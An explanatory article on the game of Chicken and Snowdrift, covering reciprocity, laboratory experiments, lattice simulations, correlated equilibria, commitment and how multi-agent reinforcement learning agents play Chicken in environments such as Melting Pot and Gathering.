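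In the Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat does badly when players make mistakes. If one player defects by accident, the two then take turns retaliating, and in Doebeli and Hauert's version each averages half of what mutual cooperation would earn. In Snowdrift, taking turns this way still earns both players an average of 3, as much as mutual cooperation. They lose points only if a second mistake leads them both to defect at once.

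Retaliation has a different drawback in Snowdrift, because a driver who retaliates by refusing to shovel stays stuck too. Against someone who never shovels, a tit-for-tat player gets 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while a player who always shovels gets 2 in every round. The payoff table in *Evolution of Cooperation*, a paper on kinship and reciprocity, has the same pattern. A driver with a reputation for stubbornness can therefore get others to shovel.

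Pavlov, another well-known strategy for repeated games, repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and switches after S or P. If one of two Pavlov players defects by mistake, the cooperator gets S and switches, while the defector gets T and keeps defecting, so both defect in the next round. Both then get P and switch back to cooperating. According to Doebeli and Hauert, models have shown that Pavlov can establish cooperation in Snowdrift as well as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that repetition tends to make players in Hawk-Dove less aggressive. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* reports that players in its model cooperate more when they judge strategies by all their past payoffs than when they remember only some of them, and that this pattern extends to Snowdrift.

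Reputation can increase or reduce cooperation. Doebeli and Hauert describe a model of Hawk-Dove in which players change partners every round but know each other's standing. A player loses good standing by cooperating with a defector. A strategy that defects only against defectors and players in bad standing often does well, and players who use it cooperate with one another. In Johnstone's model of eavesdropping, by contrast, bystanders avoid animals they have seen win. Winning is then more valuable because it also deters future rivals, so fights become more common.

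### Repeated games in the laboratory

*Human cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues, 2007) compared repeated Snowdrift with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The experimenters divided 96 students at the University of Lausanne into anonymous pairs, with 24 pairs for each game. Every pair played 12 rounds, but the players were told that the game might end after any round. The payoffs, in play money, were T = 300, R = 200, S = 100 and P = 0 in Snowdrift, and T = 400, R = 300, P = 0 and S = −100 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The four highest earners in each game won real prizes of 10 to 40 Swiss francs.

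| | Snowdrift | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cooperation in a single round | 50% | 0% |
| Observed cooperation over 12 rounds | 48% | 29% |
| Average payoff per round | 145 | 87 |
| Payoff per round if both always cooperate | 200 | 300 |

People cooperated more in Snowdrift than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but repetition raised cooperation above the single-round prediction only in the latter. Kümmerli and colleagues concluded that repetition maintains cooperation in Snowdrift but does not favour it.

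The cooperation rate alone can't confirm this, because players who took turns perfectly would also cooperate 50% of the time. But perfect turn-taking would have earned 200 per round and independent coin tosses 150, so the average payoff of 145 suggests that most pairs had not learned to coordinate. Both players must have defected in slightly more than a quarter of the rounds. Other players have learned to take turns in laboratory experiments on related games, so the failure here may have had to do with the short game or the ban on communication.

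The experiment is also a limited test of repetition. It had no group that played only once, so it compares repeated play with a theoretical prediction. The prizes went to the top four players in each game, which rewarded taking risks to get a very high score rather than earning a good average.

Kümmerli and colleagues also tried to identify players' strategies from what each player did after defecting on a cooperator. They classed players who then cooperated at least two-thirds of the time as tit-for-tat-like, and those who did so at most one-third of the time as Pavlovian. In Snowdrift, 12 players counted as tit-for-tat-like and 17 as Pavlovian, and both groups earned more than the remaining 19. This is weak evidence that people were following Pavlov, because the rule would also class someone who always defects as Pavlovian, and two observations were enough to classify a player.

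In the same experiment, pairs of women cooperated more than twice as often as pairs of men in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but there was no significant difference in Snowdrift. This is the opposite of what should happen if, as one theory holds, men defect mainly out of greed and women mainly out of fear. Snowdrift gives players no reason to defect out of fear, so women should cooperate more than men in that game, and there should be no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some groups had as few as five pairs, so the results count against the theory but don't establish a general difference between men and women.

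Not all experiments produce a match as close as that between 48% and 50%. In *The puzzle of cooperation in a game of chicken* (2012), people cooperated much more than theory predicted. Players in that experiment did not know whether they faced someone who always cooperated or someone who cooperated only when it benefited them.

Players can also punish defectors directly, instead of by refusing to cooperate themselves. In *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly*, Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013) ran Snowdrift experiments in which people could pay to impose a mild or a severe penalty. Severe penalties were not necessarily more effective, even when they cost the punisher the same as mild ones. They were clearly more effective only when people would rarely have cooperated without sanctions. Snowdrift players already have some reason to cooperate, which may be why a mild penalty is often enough.

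### Relatives and neighbours

Cooperators can also do well if they meet one another more often than they would by chance. Suppose that an animal's partner is a relative with the same strategy with probability k, and otherwise a random member of the population. Cooperators earn R, while a rare defector among them averages (1 − k)T, because it sometimes meets another defector and gets nothing. With b = 4 and c = 2, cooperators do better when 4(1 − k) < 3, which requires k to exceed 1/4, the relatedness of half-siblings. Without relatives (k = 0), cooperators would settle at 67% of the population.

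Living among neighbours might have the same effect, since offspring often settle near their parents and people copy those around them. Hauert and Doebeli tested this in simulations, published in 2004, that placed players on a lattice, a grid on which each player meets only its nearest neighbours. In the update rule that Doebeli and Hauert describe, a player compares its average payoff with that of a randomly chosen neighbour and, depending on the result, may switch to the neighbour's strategy. In a well-mixed population this rule reproduces the replicator equation, so any difference in the outcome comes from the grid.

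In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators survived on the grid when the cost was low, although they would have died out in a well-mixed population. In Snowdrift, the grid increased cooperation only when the cost-to-benefit ratio r was very small. At moderate values of r, the share of cooperators was below the well-mixed share of 1 − r, and at high values cooperators disappeared.

This happens because of which players are neighbours. The table gives average payoffs for players with four neighbours, with b = 4 in both games, c = 3 in the Snowdrift game and c = 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a well-mixed population, 40% of players would cooperate in this Snowdrift game. T is 4 in both games, so the defectors' payoffs are the same.

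| Player | Snowdrift | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator alone among defectors | 1 | −1 |
| Cooperator at the end of a line of cooperators | 1.38 | 0 |
| Cooperator in the middle of a line | 1.75 | 1 |
| Cooperator on the straight edge of a block | 2.13 | 2 |
| Defector touching one cooperator | 1 | 1 |
| Defector touching two cooperators | 2 | 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a thin line of cooperators can't grow, because the player at its end earns less than the defectors around it. Only cooperators on the edge of a compact block earn more than the defectors they face. Surviving cooperators are therefore grouped in blocks, where they mostly interact with each other.

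In Snowdrift, the cooperator at the end of a line earns 1.38 and the defectors touching it earn 1, so thin lines of cooperators grow. But a defector in the gap between two lines touches two cooperators and earns 2, more than the cooperators in those lines, so the gaps tend to stay open. Cooperators form branching filaments with a long border, where defectors can exploit many of them.

The grid also removes part of a lone cooperator's advantage. In a well-mixed population, a rare cooperator earns b − c while nearly all defectors earn nothing. On the grid, it competes with the defectors next to it, which each earn b/4 from its work. It earns more than they do only if c is less than three-quarters of b. When the cost is very low, cooperators in a line earn more than even the defectors that touch three of them, so cooperators fill the gaps. With b = 4 and c = 1, for example, these cooperators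 earn 3.25 and the defectors earn 3.

Doebeli and Hauert suggest yeast as a natural example of the Snowdrift payoffs. Yeast cells secrete an enzyme that breaks down their surroundings into food, and cells that don't secrete it can also use that food. But if no other cell makes the enzyme, a cell may do better by making it than by starving. This supports the ordering of the payoffs, but the evidence that interacting with neighbours reduces cooperation comes from simulations.

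Doebeli and Hauert report that the result holds for other neighbourhood sizes and update rules when every player either always cooperates or always defects. But when Hauert simulated players with their own probabilities of cooperating, the grid increased cooperation if players updated one at a time and reduced it if they all updated together. This was surprising because researchers had expected the randomness added by updating one at a time to harm cooperation.

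Whether players copy a random neighbour or the best-paid one can also matter. In the Snowdrift example, a cooperator at the corner of a large block of cooperators earns 1.75 and borders a defector earning 2. A player in that position who compares payoffs with one random neighbour may pick the defector and switch to defecting. One who copies the best-paid neighbour will copy a cooperator on the block's edge, who earns 2.13, and keep cooperating.

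*Extension to any number of strategies*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses this copy-the-best rule in a Hawk-Dove game with Retaliators, who fight only against Hawks. Here a Retaliator loses 1 point against a Hawk while a Dove loses nothing, and the two otherwise do equally well. Retaliators tend to disappear when players meet at random, but they survive on the grid, probably because those in a cluster mostly meet each other peacefully, while any Hawk on the cluster's border gets into damaging fights. In earlier simulations by Killingback and Doebeli, a grid also helped Retaliators spread. Playing against neighbours can therefore help a strategy that cooperates conditionally, even in games where it hurts one that always cooperates.

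### Signals and ownership

Players who meet only once can still coordinate if they respond to an outside signal. The economist Robert Aumann called it a correlated equilibrium when no player gains by disobeying the signal if the others obey it. His example is a game of Chicken with T = 7, R = 6, S = 2 and P = 0. In its mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves two-thirds of the time and averages a payoff of 4.67, and they crash in one meeting out of nine.

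Suppose a referee picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only their own move. A driver told to go straight knows that the other has been told to swerve. Going straight earns 7 and swerving would earn 6, so the driver obeys. A driver told to swerve knows only that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving then earns 6/2 + 2/2 = 4 on average, while going straight would earn 7/2 + 0/2 = 3.5, so this driver obeys too. Each driver averages (7 + 6 + 2)/3 = 5, and they never crash.

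The instructions must stay private. If a driver told to swerve learned that the other would also swerve, going straight would earn 7 instead of 6. The referee can recommend mutual swerving more than a third of the time, but no more than half. Above that, a driver told to swerve could expect to gain by going straight, because the other would be likely enough to swerve. If the referee recommends mutual swerving half the time and each of the two unequal outcomes a quarter of the time, each driver averages 5.25.

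A public signal, such as a traffic light that shows both drivers who should go, is simpler than private instructions. In Aumann's game, a fair traffic light gives each driver an average of only (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5, which is less than the mixed equilibrium, because the drivers never get the high payoff from both swerving. In Snowdrift with b = 4 and c = 2, a fair coin toss that decides who shovels gives each driver an average of 3, as much as if both always shovelled. Private instructions can't improve on that, because they are useful only when 2R is greater than T + S.

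Animals can use ownership as a public signal. An animal using the Bourgeois strategy plays Hawk on its own territory and Dove on another's. If all animals follow this strategy, every contest pairs one Hawk with one Dove and no one gets hurt. With V = 4 and C = 6, if each animal is the owner half the time, they average 2 each, compared with 0.67 in the mixed equilibrium.

Bourgeois is also stable. Against Bourgeois players, an animal that always plays Hawk meets an owner half the time and averages −1 from the fight. The other half, it meets an intruder, which retreats, and it gets 4. Its overall average is 1.5, less than the 2 that Bourgeois players average against each other. An animal that always plays Dove averages 1, because it gets nothing from owners and shares with intruders. Doebeli and Hauert note that theorists have used role-dependent strategies like this one to explain the origins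 of food sharing in humans.

The opposite custom, in which the owner leaves and the intruder takes over, gives the same payoffs and is just as stable. In one kind of spider, the occupant leaves when an intruder arrives. Ownership is far more often respected in nature, but this alone is weak evidence that animals follow a custom. Owners may win because strong animals get territories, or because owners know the territory and have more to lose. Bourgeois explains why ownership could settle a contest even between equally strong animals that value the territory equally.

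### Commitment

The standard illustration of Schelling's argument about commitment is a driver in a game of Chicken who pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. The other driver now gets 1 point for swerving or 0 for crashing, and so swerves. The driver without a steering wheel gets 4, twice the average in the mixed equilibrium. Giving up an option helps here because it changes what the opponent does, so the opponent must see the wheel go and still have time to swerve. Announcing "I won't swerve" is much less convincing, because a driver who intends to swerve could say the same.

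The trick fails if both drivers use it. Suppose they decide at the same moment whether to remove the wheel. If only one does, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both do, they crash and each get 0. If neither does, they play the ordinary game and average 2 each.

| Chicken with removable steering wheels | Other keeps the wheel | Other removes the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the wheel | 2 | 1 |
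| Remove the wheel | 4 | 0 |

These payoffs again follow the order T > R > S > P, so choosing whether to commit is itself a game of Chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each driver removes the wheel two-thirds of the time and averages 1.33 points, compared with 2 if neither could remove it. The chance of a crash rises from 25% to 47%. Being able to remove the wheel therefore helps a driver whose opponent can't, but it makes both worse off when both can do it and neither can move first.

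Schelling later argued that each side should make it easier for the other to retreat, and the online guide *The Game of Chicken* quotes his advice to help separate an adversary's prestige from the dispute. His example was the Cuban missile crisis, after which Khrushchev could claim to have pulled back from the brink of war, not to have backed away from President Kennedy. Less humiliation raises S in the payoff table. If S rises from 1 to 2 for both drivers in the ordinary Chicken game, each swerves two-thirds of the time instead of half, and the chance of a crash falls from 25% to 11%.

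## What do learning agents do when the payoff table is built into the environment?

When two simple learning programs play Chicken against each other many times, one often ends up going straight and the other swerving. Each program has only adjusted to the other, and chance determines which one swerves. The result resembles what happens when one driver throws out the steering wheel, although neither program has committed itself to anything.

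### The payoff table as an environment

The simplest environment is the table itself. In each round, both agents choose an action at the same moment, and each receives its own payoff as a reward. In the barest version an agent observes nothing else. Its memory consists of two numbers, its estimates of what swerving and going straight earn. After each round, it changes the estimate for the action it took:

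new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate).

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest reward. An independent learner of this kind usually takes the action with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other.

Suppose two such agents, A and B, play the Chicken table from the first section, in which swerving earns 3 or 1 and going straight earns 4 or 0. All estimates start at 0, α is 1/2, and an agent with equal estimates tosses a coin. In the first round, A happens to go straight and B to swerve.

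| After round | A: swerve | A: straight | B: swerve | B: straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.88 | 0 |

After one round, each agent prefers the action it just took, so both repeat it. A's estimate for going straight rises towards 4, and B's estimate for swerving rises towards 1. If B tries going straight, it crashes, gets 0 and goes back to swerving. The two agents run identical programs, and B would be earning 4 if the coin flips had gone the other way.

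If both agents go straight in the first round, they each get 0, no estimate changes, and they choose at random again. If both swerve, their estimates for swerving rise to 1.5 and they keep swerving. Two times out of three, one agent swerves and the other goes straight in the first round that changes any estimate.

Cooperation is also easy to upset. Once both agents' estimates for swerving are close to 3, an agent that experiments with going straight gets 4. Three such experiments raise its estimate for going straight from 0 to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and from then on it prefers to go straight. Its partner's estimate for swerving falls towards 1, but if the partner has never tried going straight, its estimate for that action is still 0, so it keeps swerving.

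Researchers normally use much smaller learning rates, so a single round changes each agent's behavior less. The incentives still push the two agents away from the mixed equilibrium, in which each swerves half the time. If A goes straight slightly more often than that, B learns to swerve more, which raises A's payoff from going straight.

An agent that also observes the previous round can learn to choose its action based on what happened. It keeps a pair of estimates for each of the four possible outcomes of that round, eight in all. Its action now affects what both agents observe next, so its update also includes the estimated value of the next situation, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. With this memory it can represent tit-for-tat, Pavlov or taking turns. Against a partner that always plays tit-for-tat, it would learn to keep swerving in this Chicken table if γ is above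 1/2, the same threshold as for the chance of another round in the previous section. This result assumes a fixed partner, which neither agent has when both are learning.

The outcome also depends on whether agents choose single actions or whole strategies. In *Learning with repeated-game strategies*, Ioannou and Romero (2014) simulated learners that chose strategies for a repeated game. In Chicken, the most common strategies were Pavlov and grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Both keep cooperating with a partner that uses the same strategy. Across the four games simulated, pairs that settled quickly ended up cooperating, while pairs that settled extremely slowly did not.

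### Learners with an aspiration level

In 2002 the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache studied a different kind of learner in Chicken, Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. This learner compares each payoff with a fixed aspiration level. It becomes more likely to repeat an action if the payoff was above that level, and less likely if the payoff was below it.

In the Chicken table, the aspiration level alone determines the possible results. If it is below 1, a driver who swerves alone is satisfied with 1 point and the other with 4, so the unequal outcome can become permanent. Between 1 and 3, only mutual swerving satisfies both drivers, and above 3 no outcome does.

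Macy and Flache called the route to cooperation "stochastic collusion". Two learners alternate irregularly between cooperating and defecting until a chance run of mutual cooperation reinforces itself. Suppose the aspiration level is 2 and each driver starts with a 50% chance of swerving. Each payoff of 3 closes a quarter of the gap between a driver's current chance of swerving and 100%, so two rounds of mutual swerving raise it to 63% and then 72%. Starting from 50%, the chance that such a run never ends is only about 0.8%. But if payoffs of 4 and 0 have twice as strong an effect as payoffs of 3 and 1, failed runs tend to bring both drivers back towards 50%, where another run can begin.

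Macy and Flache pointed out that this works only in a narrow range of aspiration levels. It also depends on agents being satisfied with less than the highest payoff. A driver who aspires to 2 and gets 3 by swerving becomes more likely to swerve again, while the agents in the earlier example compare that 3 with the 4 they could get by going straight.

### Early grid versions

Around the same time, computer scientists began to study conflicts like Chicken on small grids, where an agent needs several moves to reach an outcome. Two agents might start in opposite corners, with their shortest routes passing through the same square. Each does best by taking its shortest route while the other takes a longer one. If both take their shortest routes, they collide.

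Littman and Stone had examined in 2001 what happens when an ordinary learner meets a program that is stubborn or makes threats. In *Correlated Q-Learning*, Greenwald and Hall (2003) instead had agents estimate the value to each player of every pair of actions in every position. These estimates form a small payoff table for each position, and the agents choose their actions by finding a correlated equilibrium of that table, like the one a referee creates in Aumann's example. Greenwald and Hall tested the method on grid games that included a version of Chicken. It can avoid collisions that independent learners have to discover by trial and error, but it requires each agent to know the other's rewards and both to follow a common signal.

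### Chicken in the Matrix

The best-documented modern version belongs to Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments that DeepMind released in 2021 and expanded the following year. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, describe more than 50 environments and over 250 tests. Several of the environments have names ending in "in the Matrix" because an ordinary payoff table, or matrix, determines the rewards. The Chicken version uses this one:

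| Payoff to the player choosing the row | Other plays dove | Other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 3 | 2 |
| Hawk | 5 | 0 |

An agent chooses between dove and hawk indirectly, by walking around a grid world and picking up green resources, which count towards dove, and red ones, which count towards hawk. When it fires an "interaction beam" at another agent, the program converts both inventories into mixed strategies. An agent with six green and one red, for instance, plays dove with a weight of 6/7 and hawk with 1/7. The program then rewards each agent with its average payoff under the two mixed strategies, calculated from the table without a random draw.

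After the encounter, both agents disappear for a few steps and return with one resource of each colour. This starting inventory corresponds to an even mixture of hawk and dove, which is also the table's mixed equilibrium.

An agent sees a colour image covering nine rows of squares ahead, one behind and five columns to either side. It can move in four directions, turn left or right, or fire the beam. It knows its own inventory but not anyone else's, so the only way to tell what a partner is about to play is to watch which resources the partner collects.

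The environment comes in two versions. "Repeated" has two players, who are out of the game for 5 steps after each encounter. "Arena" has eight players, who are out for 50 steps. Each encounter still involves only two players, so agents in Arena can choose whom to approach. Episodes last at least 1,000 steps. After that, each further block of 100 steps has a 10% chance of being the last, so episodes average about 2,000 steps and agents can't plan around a known final round. Trained agents usually meet more than 50 times in an episode of Repeated.

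*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the first edition, which had different rules. Inventories started empty by default, so an agent that picked up a single red resource played pure hawk. After an encounter, only the loser's inventory was reset, so the winner could carry its resources into the next one. Researchers therefore can't directly compare scores from the two editions.

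### Does taking turns pay?

In this table T = 5, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 0, which gives the Chicken ordering, T > R > S > P. But it fails the condition 2R > T + S that Leibo and colleagues set for a social dilemma, because 2R is 6 and T + S is 7. Their table, with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, meets it. In this table, two players who take turns playing hawk average 3.5 each per encounter, while two who always play dove get 3 each.

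If one player always plays hawk and the other always plays dove, their combined payoff is 7 each round, the same as if they took turns. Independent learners tend to fall into this unequal outcome, in which the hawk player gets 5 every time and the dove player gets 2. A researcher who looks only at the average reward can't distinguish it from a fair rotation.

Every agent begins with one resource of each colour in its inventory, so it can approach a pure strategy but never reach it. The next table shows the payoffs when each player adds a given number of resources of a single colour before an encounter.

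| Resources added | T | R | S | P | 2R | T + S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.11 | 2.89 | 2.11 | 1.89 | 5.78 | 5.22 |
| 5 | 4.08 | 3.06 | 1.94 | 0.92 | 6.12 | 6.02 |
| 7 | 4.27 | 3.06 | 1.94 | 0.73 | 6.12 | 6.21 |
| No limit | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The ordering T > R > S > P holds in every row, but 2R is greater than T + S when each player has collected fewer than six resources, and the two are equal at six. Agapiou and colleagues trained many of their test partners to collect at least five or seven before an encounter. At five, two doves earn slightly more than two players who take turns, and at seven they earn slightly less. Collecting more also takes time, which leaves fewer encounters in an episode. Taking turns earns half a point more per encounter in the payoff table, but this advantage almost disappears at the inventories that agents are likely to carry.

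In Arena, the benefit of pairing a hawk with a dove depends on who meets whom. If eight players met at random and used pure strategies, the average payoff would peak at 3.06 when each played dove seven-eighths of the time, barely above the 3 that everyone would earn by always playing dove. The average could reach 3.5 only if hawks sought out doves and avoided one another.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

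Agents that train together can become so used to one another that they fail with other agents. Melting Pot therefore separates training from testing. Researchers may train a group of agents in an environment for as long as they like. In a test, these "focal" agents share the environment with "background" agents they did not encounter in training, and the score is the average reward of the focal agents alone.

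The focal agents don't train further during a test, so they can adapt to a partner only through what they remember from the current episode.

The next table lists the main types of partner in the two-player Chicken tests and the long-run payoff per encounter, assuming for simplicity that both players use pure strategies.

| Partner | Best response | Payoff from best response | Always dove | Always hawk |
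|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dove | Hawk | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Always hawk | Dove | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | Dove | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Alternate hawk and dove | 3.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Dove at first, then hawk | Hawk, then dove | 5, then 2 | 3, then 2 | 5, then 0 |
| Hawk until punished, then tit-for-tat | Hawk to punish, then alternate | 3.5 | 2 | 0 |

The ten tests also include a partner that may be either a hawk or a dove, a grim trigger player that tolerates one defection, and tit-for-tat players that sometimes play hawk without provocation.

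A high score doesn't show that an agent is cooperative, since the focal agent scores best against partners who always play dove by exploiting them. An agent can also get the best possible result against hawks and grim triggers by always playing dove, without paying any attention to its partner. The more demanding tests require the agent to find the rhythm of taking turns or respond to a change in its partner's behaviour.

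An agent punishes a partner who starts as a hawk by playing hawk too, which earns it 0 instead of the 2 it would get by yielding. If one punishment is enough to make the partner take turns, the agent then earns 1.5 more per encounter than it would by yielding, so it recovers the lost 2 within two encounters.

A harder problem is that grim trigger and tit-for-tat behave identically until someone defects. Over 50 encounters, an agent that always plays dove earns 150 against either. If it plays hawk in the first encounter and the partner uses tit-for-tat, the agent can earn 175 by taking turns with the partner at playing hawk. If the partner uses grim trigger, the agent earns 5 once and at most 2 in each later encounter, for a total of at most 103. Trying hawk is therefore worthwhile only if the agent considers tit-for-tat at least about twice as likely as grim trigger. Grim trigger is also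 an odd punishment in Chicken, because the agent using it earns 5 in every later encounter if the offender gives way.

Arena has seven tests. Three place focal agents among bots that retaliate after one, two or up to three defections, and one mixes pure hawks with pure doves. In another, five focal agents play with three bots that always play dove. Agapiou and colleagues say the focal agents can score highly by playing hawk, but this is true only if they choose their partners. If all five always played hawk and met the other players at random, most of each agent's encounters would be with another hawk, and it would average 2.14, less than the 3 it would get if all five played dove.

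### How well the baseline agents did

Agapiou and colleagues trained three types of agent on every environment, each for a billion steps and in three separate runs. All three used one neural network to interpret the image and a second, with memory, to track what had happened in the episode. Two, ACB and V-MPO, were general-purpose learning methods. The third, OPRE, was designed for environments with several agents and could also use the other players' observations during training.

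Raw rewards differ greatly between environments, so the scores run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. Usually the worst is an agent that acts at random, and the best is an "exploiter" trained directly on the test. In some tests the exploiter did no better than the random agent, which made the other scores look artificially high. Agapiou and colleagues list these tests, and none is a Chicken test.

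On average over the whole collection, ACB did best, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE, the method designed for multi-agent play. The order was different in the first edition, and Agapiou and colleagues attribute ACB's rise mainly to adding a component that rescales rewards, which V-MPO already had. They didn't tune the methods carefully and offered the scores as a rough guide to what standard methods achieve.

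The agents scored close to random with unfamiliar partners in three groups of environments, including Running with Scissors, which uses the same collecting and firing rules as Chicken but takes its rewards from a rock-paper-scissors table. In most other environments they did better than random but still had considerable room for improvement. Chicken should be more forgiving than Running with Scissors, because a player who always plays dove gets at least 2, whereas every fixed choice in rock-paper-scissors loses to some opponent.

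Agapiou and colleagues also trained "prosocial" agents, which shared their rewards during training so that each learned to raise the group's average. These did worse overall than self-interested agents, partly because a shared reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions helped. But only prosocial agents did significantly better than random in Clean Up, where agents must maintain a shared resource. They also did best in the Matrix versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation gives a pair its highest total. In the Chicken table, a shared reward would instead encourage two strongly committed agents to split into a hawk and a dove, and each would receive the same reward in either role.

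### Later methods and faster environments

Most later work on these environments tries to prepare agents for partners they haven't met. *RPM* (2022) used the eight-player Chicken game for this purpose. It stores earlier versions of the agents, ranks them by the rewards they earned in training, and brings them back as partners, so that a learner trains with both weak and strong players.

In *Bidirectional Distillation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that old versions of the same agents are too similar to what a learner already knows. In Chicken, for example, if everyone in training has come to prefer dove, the old versions may offer little practice against hawks. An agent that has learned to exploit doves would then crash when it meets a hawk. Adding randomness to the training partners doesn't solve this, because it can at most make them indifferent between hawk and dove.

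Feng and colleagues' method randomly replaces some agents during training with substitutes. The substitutes learn to imitate the agents' past behaviour for a while, then learn to favour actions the agents would not have chosen. The researchers tested the method on five tasks, including two-player Chicken in the Matrix, and report that it outperformed the methods they compared it with.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, changed the environment as well as the partners. They trained on five Melting Pot environments and tested on a sixth, with Chicken among the six. Their agent stores a record of how teammates and opponents have behaved, retrieves relevant episodes and uses them to generate the settings of its policy network. They too report better results than earlier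 methods. But an agent that has already learned how red and green resources work faces a much easier test than one that still has to learn this, so the two papers' results don't show which method is better at Chicken.

Average scores over many environments are even less informative about this game. *Beyond the high score* (2025) analysed 26 entries to a Melting Pot competition across 51 tests and recorded which of 16 demands each test placed on an agent. That approach would suit Chicken, where exploiting a dove and yielding to a hawk can both raise a score but require opposite behaviour.

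Training on Melting Pot also takes a lot of computing power. Agapiou and colleagues ran the simulation on ordinary processors and the learning on six specialised chips. *JaxMARL* (2023) includes a faster alternative, STORM (Spatial-Temporal Representations of Matrix Games), in a library of environments that run on the same graphics processors as the learning. Agents in STORM again collect resources on a grid, and the researcher supplies the payoff table, so the same program can run Chicken or the Prisoner's Dilemma. Researchers have used STORM to study opponent shaping, in which an agent tries to influence what others learn.

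*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) used STORM with a simple coordination payoff table. In this version, agents see a five-by-five area in front of them. When two agents interact, the program draws one coin at random from each agent's collection, and the two coins determine the payoffs. Each experiment ran on a single graphics processor and took between one minute and 24 hours.

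The random draw makes it harder for an agent to infer its partner's mixture. In Melting Pot, an agent that knows its own inventory can work out its partner's exact mixture from the reward it receives. If one agent plays 6/7 hawk and the other 6/7 dove, the first always gets 4.08. With a random draw from the same inventories, it would get 5 in 73% of encounters and crash in 12% of them, so a single crash would be poor evidence that the partner had switched to hawk.

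Melting Pot was still in use in 2026, when *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* trained agents with different personas on three of its environments and tested whether the personas could still be told apart by their behaviour. For its two-player matrix game, the paper used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma instead of Chicken.

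## Can the same incentives arise from the rules of a simulated world?

In Melting Pot's version of Chicken, agents walk around and collect resources, but the program still calculates their rewards from a payoff table. Researchers can also build a world without a payoff table, setting rules such as how fast food grows back and what a weapon does, and then test whether those rules give agents an incentive to defect. Leibo and colleagues proposed a way to run this test and applied it to two worlds they built, a fruit-picking game called Gathering and a hunting game called Wolfpack.

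### Measuring a payoff table

In such a world, cooperating and defecting describe an agent's whole policy, not a single move. To tell them apart, the researcher picks a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent fires at others, and sets two thresholds. Policies that score below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither.

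If two players each choose a cooperative or a defecting policy, there are four possible long-run payoffs. Leibo and colleagues call the world a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting position, these payoffs meet the four conditions that define a social dilemma in a payoff table. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P) and better than cooperating with a defector (R > S). The other two conditions, given in the first section, are 2R > T + S and at least one of greed (T > R) and fear (P > S).

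A world that meets the conditions through greed alone has the payoffs of Chicken.

To estimate the four payoffs, researchers train some agents in versions of the world that encourage peaceful behaviour and others in versions that encourage aggression. They then draw one cooperative and one defecting policy for each player, play an episode with each of the four pairings, and enter the rewards in the matching cells of a table. They repeat this with new draws until the average rewards converge. The table of averages is called an empirical payoff matrix.

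The estimates depend on which policies are used. For example, a cooperative policy trained in a peaceful world may never have learned to dodge an attacker, so it could produce a lower S than a more experienced cooperator would. The table also leaves out every policy that belongs to neither group, including any that would beat both.

### Gathering

Gathering has two agents and a patch of apples. Each apple earns 1 point and grows back after a set number of steps. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a rival that takes two hits drops out of the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no points, so an agent's only reason to do it is to have the apples to itself.

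Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps in versions of the game with different apple regrowth and player removal times, and measured how often the agents fired while both were in play. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences mostly appeared early in training, and when the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

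The cooperators in the payoff tables came from versions with plentiful apples and short removals, and the defectors came from versions with scarce apples and long removals. Most of the resulting social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, with both greed and fear. The greed is the temptation to remove the rival and take all the apples. The fear arises because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets the apples to itself. Two aggressive agents keep removing each other, so each has some time alone with the apples, and P is higher than S.

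### A cost that only the victim pays

Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "conflict cost", and agents became more aggressive as it rose. Hawk-Dove predicts the opposite effect, since the share of Hawks is V/C and a more serious injury C therefore makes animals more peaceful. The effects differ because only animals that fight each other risk injury in Hawk-Dove, whereas in Gathering the victim is removed whether or not it fought, and the attacker gets the apples that the victim would have picked.

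Suppose one apple appears every ten steps and two peaceful agents share the apples equally. If one agent removes the other for 50 steps, it picks five apples instead of 2.5. If the removal lasts only ten steps, it gains half an apple, which may not make up for the time it spent aiming. The attacker gains nothing if apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, because the rival wasn't reducing the number it could pick. This fits the finding that agents fired less where apples were plentiful.

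| Change to the rules | T | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse injuries in Hawk-Dove | same | same | lower |
| Longer removal in Gathering | higher | lower | about the same |

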